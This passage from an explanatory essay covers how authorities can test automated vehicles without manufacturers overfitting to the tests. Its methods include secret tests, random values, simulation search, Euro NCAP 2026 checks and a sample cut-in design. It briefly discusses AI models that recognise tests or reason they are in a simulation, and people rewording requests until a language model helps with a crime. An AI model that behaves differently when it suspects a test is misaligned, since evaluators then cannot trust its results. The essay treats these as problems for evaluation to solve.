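If the model recognises 90% of the 3,000 tests, only 300 count, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound. An assessor usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognises, because it may recognise a test without this appearing in its output.

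Even the lower bound may be too high. If customers give the agent ten million tasks a day and one in 1,000 gives it a chance to delete something it should not, it will have 10,000 such chances a day. A failure rate of 0.1% would mean ten incidents a day, and 1% would mean 100. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage each incident does and whether the customer can undo it, neither of which the pass rate measures.

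The calculation also assumes that nobody is looking for the failures. Pedestrians rarely look for ways to make an automated vehicle crash, but people who want a language model to help with a crime will try one wording after another and share those that work. A failure that occurs in one in 100,000 ordinary requests may then occur every time for anyone who knows the right wording. Passing a fixed set of requests is therefore only weak evidence that a model will withstand deliberate misuse.

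An assessor can learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. If the agent deletes the files even once, the developer knows it is capable of this and can investigate why. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take such behaviour seriously even when the model reasoned that it was in a simulation. Otherwise a developer could count every pass as evidence of safety and dismiss every failure as a side effect of testing.

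## Hidden, varied and renewed tests

An assessor can make overfitting to a catalogue harder by keeping some tests secret, drawing test values at random, searching for failures in simulation, or replacing old tests with new ones based on what happens on the road. Each method catches some kinds of overfitting and misses others, so a sound procedure needs several.

### Tests the developer has not seen

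An authority using held-out tests writes more tests than it needs and splits them at random into a published group and a secret one. The manufacturer submits a final software version, and the authority runs both groups on it. The random split should make the two groups about equally hard, so if the vehicle does clearly better on the published tests, its developer has probably tuned it to them.

The best measurements of this kind come from AI, where some language models did worse on newly written arithmetic problems than on the public ones. But the comparison needs many tests. If a system's true pass rate is 80% in both groups, chance will often produce a gap of 2 percentage points with 1,000 tests in each group, and a gap of 10 points with 30. Thirty track tests in each group would therefore reveal only severe overfitting.

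Secret tests written in the same way as the public ones miss the same weaknesses, such as software that brakes only for the standard dummy's outline. An authority can change one feature of each familiar scenario to find these weaknesses, as the Fail2Drive benchmark does.

A secret test also loses value each time a developer learns something from it. By Hoeffding's inequality, an authority that wants to measure one submission's pass rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence needs about 740 randomly chosen tests. If the authority answers only "fail" until a version passes, ten submissions require about 1,200 tests, because the developer could have planned all ten versions in advance. If the authority also names the failed tests, the developer can tailor the next version to them, and 1,200 tests are no longer enough.

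New questions do not solve this problem if they resemble the old ones. Users of the Chatbot Arena website keep supplying new questions, but Singh and colleagues concluded that even a little of the site's data could help a developer prepare for them.

No approval authority is publicly known to keep a secret scenario catalogue for automated driving. The closest equivalents are the test values that authorities choose under UN Regulation No. 157 and the confirmatory tests in the UN's 2026 rules. GlobalAutoRegs summarises an SAE proposal to let assessors request evidence on missing scenarios. This would not add held-out tests, because the manufacturer would know each scenario before anyone ran it.

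### How many random runs it takes

An authority can also publish the ranges of speeds and gaps and draw the exact values at random after the manufacturer has submitted its software. If the system fails in a share p of the range, the chance that n random runs include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault appears in 1% of runs, an authority that runs 30 independent tests has a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of seeing it at least once, and would miss it about three times out of four.

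| Share of the range in which the system fails | Chance that 30 runs find a failure | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 2,995 |

The calculation assumes that the system always fails in the affected part of the range. If it fails there only half the time, 95% certainty requires 598 runs instead of 299.

A system that fails in 1% of the tested range can fail in more or less than 1% of real cut-ins. If testers draw every gap from 5 to 60 metres equally often, they test very short gaps more often than drivers leave them. To estimate how often the system would fail on the road, testers have to draw each gap as often as it occurs in traffic, or correct for the difference afterwards.

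Varying speeds and gaps at random doesn't prevent overfitting to features that stay the same in every run, so testers also need to vary what the vehicle's sensors detect.

### Euro NCAP's random checks

Euro NCAP rates systems that assist a human driver, but its 2026 rules are the best-documented attempt to vary vehicle tests. The organisation had found that small changes to its tests had a large effect. Adriano Palao, its technical manager for driver assistance, said in Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up* that some manufacturers were "sub-optimising their systems to perform well in our tests", while others took a thorough approach aimed at real traffic.

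Palao, Schram and colleagues describe the research behind this in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*. Testers added a parked car, traffic cones or a roadside object to simple scenarios, or changed the pedestrian's clothing. Some cars that did well in the original test then braked much less effectively. This supports Palao's account, but the study was exploratory. Its overview covers four unnamed cars and records only whether a change affected none, fewer than half, more than half or all of the runs.

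The new rules greatly enlarge the set of possible tests. The scenario in which a car ahead brakes used to have four test cases. It now has 11 combinations of speeds and seven points of impact, which together form a grid. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The manufacturer predicts the result in each cell of the grid. For a car approaching a stationary motorcycle at 60 km/h, for example, green means no impact, yellow an impact at up to 10 km/h, and red an impact at more than 30 km/h.
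2. Euro NCAP randomly picks three to five cells from the standard range and two from a harder, extended range. It leaves out cells for which the manufacturer predicted red.
3. It also randomly picks one variation for the standard tests, such as a pedestrian who walks slightly faster or a human driver in place of the steering robot. If the car does worse than predicted, the laboratory repeats the test without the variation.
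4. The manufacturer loses points if the results are worse than its predictions.

Three checks reveal little about a single scenario. If one prediction in ten is too optimistic, there is a 73% chance that three random checks will all match. But the rules provide for up to 87 standard checks across all the frontal scenarios. If a manufacturer exaggerated 3% of its predictions in every scenario, 87 checks would have a 93% chance of finding at least one mismatch. The procedure is much better at detecting exaggeration across all the scenarios than exaggeration confined to one.

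The penalties determine whether a manufacturer gains by exaggerating. Suppose a car performs perfectly in 80% of the cells and fails in the rest, and the manufacturer predicts green everywhere. An honest prediction would earn 80% of the points. With three checks, the false prediction earns all the points if all three match, 67% if two match, and none otherwise, which averages about 77%. If the predictions come from an accepted simulation, one match out of three still earns 33%, which raises the average to 80%. Leaving aside repeat runs and tolerances, the manufacturer then loses nothing on average by exaggerating.

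Euro NCAP publishes the variations in detail in *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), so a manufacturer can prepare for all of them. A Swedish project, in close contact with Euro NCAP, developed the variations for crossing pedestrians, according to Vinnova's *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance (VERDAS)*. Preparing for the variations should still make cars safer, because software that brakes correctly for many walking speeds and directions is more useful than software that handles only one of each.

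Palao and colleagues acknowledge two larger weaknesses. The variations count for only about 10% of the score, so a car can earn a good rating without handling them well. Euro NCAP also relies mainly on the manufacturer's own data for changes in appearance, weather and glare. It may check some of these conditions on the track, but the changes most likely to expose software that has overfitted to the test dummy get the least independent testing.

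Hesse (2026), in *Euro NCAP 2026*, reports that nine of the ten cars in the November round already earned five stars under the new rules. Manufacturers may have improved their systems, or the stars may still depend mostly on tests they could prepare for. Comparing each car's results with and without the variations would help to settle this. The stars are less informative because they combine crash avoidance with crash protection and much else.

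Michiel van Ratingen, the head of Euro NCAP, told Smy in *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing* that its testers would increasingly choose any case they found interesting within a declared range. Euro NCAP already uses road tests for speed-sign recognition and plans to extend them to other assistance systems from 2029. Road tests are harder to prepare for, but Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues warn that developers can overfit even to a test in real traffic if they know the area in advance.

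### Searching for failures in simulation

Importance sampling can find failures in fewer runs, because testers concentrate on the cases they expect to be hard. Suppose a system fails in 1% of the range, and 80% of those failures lie in the hardest fifth, where gaps are short and speed differences large. The failure rate is then 4% in that fifth and 0.25% elsewhere. If testers make 80% of their runs in the hardest fifth, each run has a 3.25% chance of finding a failure:

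0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 0.25% = 3.25%

Testers then need 91 runs instead of 299 for a 95% chance of finding a failure. To estimate the overall failure rate, they count each failure in the hardest fifth of scenarios as a quarter of a failure and each failure elsewhere as four. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) cites work that applied importance sampling to lane changes.

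The method can also make failures harder to find. If all the failures lie in the supposedly easy part, each run has only a 0.25% chance of finding one, and the testers need about 1,200 runs. A developer who trained a system intensively on short gaps might have created this pattern of failures.

Adaptive search can find hard cases without testers knowing in advance where they are. Schütt, Otten and Sax (2023), in *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, simulated a car turning right at a junction while a truck and another car hid a pedestrian. Their program measured how close each run came to a collision, fitted a statistical model to the results, and used the model to choose the next values to test. After about 400 runs, it had mapped a narrow band of starting positions and waiting times at which the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian.

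A grid with 20 values for each of the three parameters would have required 8,000 runs, and a fourth parameter would have raised that to 160,000. The search also showed that one parameter, the speed of the other car, hardly mattered.

Near misses guide such a search towards collisions. This works for braking, where the distance to the pedestrian shrinks gradually as the timing gets worse. It works less well for a camera that fails to recognise one unusual trailer, because the results for similar trailers may show no sign of the problem. Schütt and colleagues note in their survey that optimisation can never guarantee that it has found the most critical case. An assessor also can't apply the rule of three to these runs, because the program chose them for their danger.

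Errors in the simulator limit which faults testing can find, however many runs are made. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the simulator reproduces a given fault. If the fault affects 1% of the range, 299 random runs will find it with a probability of 57%, and a million runs with a probability of only 60%. The simulator may also show collisions that would not happen on the road, and a search for collisions will tend to find those too. Testers have to confirm them on a track, which takes back some of the time the search saved.

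Under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), the manufacturer runs the simulations and may assume "perfect perception", meaning that the simulated sensors detect every object in their field of view. Such a simulation can reveal late braking but not a failure to recognise a pedestrian.

Euro NCAP then repeats randomly chosen cases on the track, and at least 75% of them must match the simulation. For straight-line scenarios, the provisional limits allow braking to start up to 0.2 seconds earlier or later than simulated. At 50 km/h the car covers 2.8 metres in that time, so a simulated near miss could be a collision on the track.

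### Renewing the list from field data

Authorities need a supply of new tests because manufacturers prepare for published tests and secret ones leak. Incidents involving vehicles in service can provide new tests. If a driver hesitates halfway through cutting in and this causes an automated vehicle to brake too late, engineers can reconstruct the event, describe it as a functional scenario and vary its speeds and distances.

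The passenger-side crash test that IIHS introduced shows how useful a new test can be. IIHS measured the weakness in passenger-side protection by running extra crash tests, and accident records alone might not have revealed it so soon.

VBOX Automotive's *Why Euro NCAP is shifting the rules of ADAS testing* describes a plan to collect field data whenever a car's emergency systems activate, including when the car avoids a crash. Euro NCAP could use the data to revise its tests but not to score cars. The data would miss failures that don't activate these systems, such as those of Waymo's taxis near school buses, so authorities also need reports from police, schools and other road users.

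Renewing tests also takes time. If a new kind of dangerous cut-in occurs five times a year across a fleet, a catalogue that changes every three years may not include it until 15 have happened. In its introduction to the EU's 2022 rule for driverless vehicles, the European Commission calls for regular review of the use cases the rule covers, but this review concerns the types of service and does not set a timetable for replacing tests.

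New tests also make it harder to compare results across years. If vehicles passed 95% of the tests in 2026 and pass 90% in 2027, either the vehicles are worse or the tests are harder. An authority can find out which by running some of the 2026 software on the 2027 tests. If its pass rate also falls by 5 points, the new tests are probably harder by about that much. Manufacturers would have to keep old versions available for this.

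### Whether authorities should publish everything

Manufacturers can reasonably object that nobody should lose permission to sell a vehicle for failing a standard they could not have known. An authority might also choose harder secret tests for a foreign company than for a domestic one, and outsiders would have no way to check.

Public tests are also easier to correct. If the programming benchmark in which OpenAI found faulty checks had been secret, only its owner could have found them. An authority using a faulty secret test might refuse a safe vehicle without anyone noticing the mistake.

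The most serious objection to hidden tests is that an authority may leave people at risk by keeping a dangerous situation secret to preserve a test, since manufacturers would have fixed the problem if they had known about it.

These are good reasons to publish the standard and every known danger, but not every test run. A learner driver knows the traffic rules and what the examiner will assess, but not the route or who will step into the road. An authority can likewise warn all manufacturers that drivers sometimes hesitate halfway through a cut-in, but withhold the speeds, vehicles and timing it will use. It can publish the runs after its decision, so that the manufacturer can challenge them and outsiders can check for unequal treatment. Published runs can no longer serve as hidden tests, so the authority has to be able to write new ones.

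Random tests can still be repeatable. Once the computer has chosen a gap of 23 metres, robots can reproduce it as precisely as a gap printed in a regulation. Euro NCAP keeps a car within 5 centimetres of its intended path in most tests, and allows the impact speed to differ from the prediction by 2 km/h. If a test without a variation turns out worse than predicted, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and both must succeed. This rule protects manufacturers from accidental failures, but it also means that a system that succeeds in 80% of runs of a test would pass it 93% of the time.

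Some of the extra work falls on manufacturers. AB Dynamics' *Five lessons from the first six months of Euro NCAP 2026* reports that a scenario that once required a handful of runs can now require dozens. AB Dynamics sells test equipment and so benefits from more testing, but the larger test grids make the estimate plausible.

Authorities need more skill and better access to run thousands of secret simulations. The assessor must connect the manufacturer's actual driving software to a simulator that the assessor understands, because the manufacturer would see the tests if it ran them itself. A small authority may be unable to do this alone. Several could share a laboratory and a collection of tests, although a leak would then affect all of them.

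### A design for one cut-in category

As an illustration, suppose an authority wants to test how an ADS handles cars that cut in on a motorway. No authority is known to use the following design.

| | Publish in advance | Hold back until after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A vehicle from the next lane moves into the gap ahead; all known dangerous forms of this | Variants that change one feature, such as a car towing a boat |
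| Values | Speeds of 60 to 130 km/h, speed differences of up to 40 km/h, gaps of 5 to 60 metres | The values in each run |
| Pass rule | The cut-in formula from No. 157, and a performance model for cases outside it | Nothing |
| Appearance | The types of vehicle, light and weather that the tests may include | The particular vehicles, colours and loads |
| Procedure | How the authority draws values, the number of runs, and the rule for retries | The random numbers that determine the runs |

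The authority first records the identification number of the submitted software. It then draws and simulates about 3,700 cut-ins in which the pass rule requires the system to avoid a collision. A system that fails one in 1,000 of these cut-ins has a 2.5% chance of getting through them all without a collision, while one that fails one in 100,000 has a 96% chance.

After a failure, the manufacturer may repair the software and try again with newly drawn values. A poor system could eventually pass by luck if it were allowed enough identical attempts, so each new attempt has about 700 more runs than the last. This halves a poor system's chance of passing each time, from 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, and keeps its total chance below 5% however often the manufacturer tries.

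Next, the authority uses about 400 runs to search adaptively for the worst cases. These runs do not count towards the failure rate, but the manufacturer must explain any collision that the pass rule required the system to avoid.

The authority also simulates 300 hidden variants and pairs each with an ordinary cut-in at the same speeds and gap. The system may avoid a collision in all 600 runs, so it compares safety margins as well. If the shortest time to collision averages 2.5 seconds in the ordinary runs and 1.5 seconds in the variants, the software probably relies on something that the variants changed.

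The 4,400 runs of the first attempt and the 300 ordinary cut-ins for comparison would take about 26 hours on one computer if each lasted 20 seconds and ran in real time. Simulating camera images in detail could take much longer.

Finally, the authority makes 30 runs on a track: ten random cut-ins, ten of the worst cases from the search and ten hidden variants with real vehicles or unfamiliar targets. These runs mainly check the simulator. If the vehicle repeatedly brakes later than it did in simulation, the authority should reject the simulated evidence until the manufacturer explains the difference.

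The authority should remove a hidden variant from the secret set as soon as a manufacturer learns its details, which under this design happens after each decision. It should also retire any variant found to have a faulty pass rule, and any it has not used for three years, since traffic and vehicles will have changed. If vehicles start to do better on old variants than on new ones of similar difficulty, details have probably leaked, and the authority should replace the whole set. Retired variants that are sound go onto the public list, so that manufacturers can rerun them after every software update.
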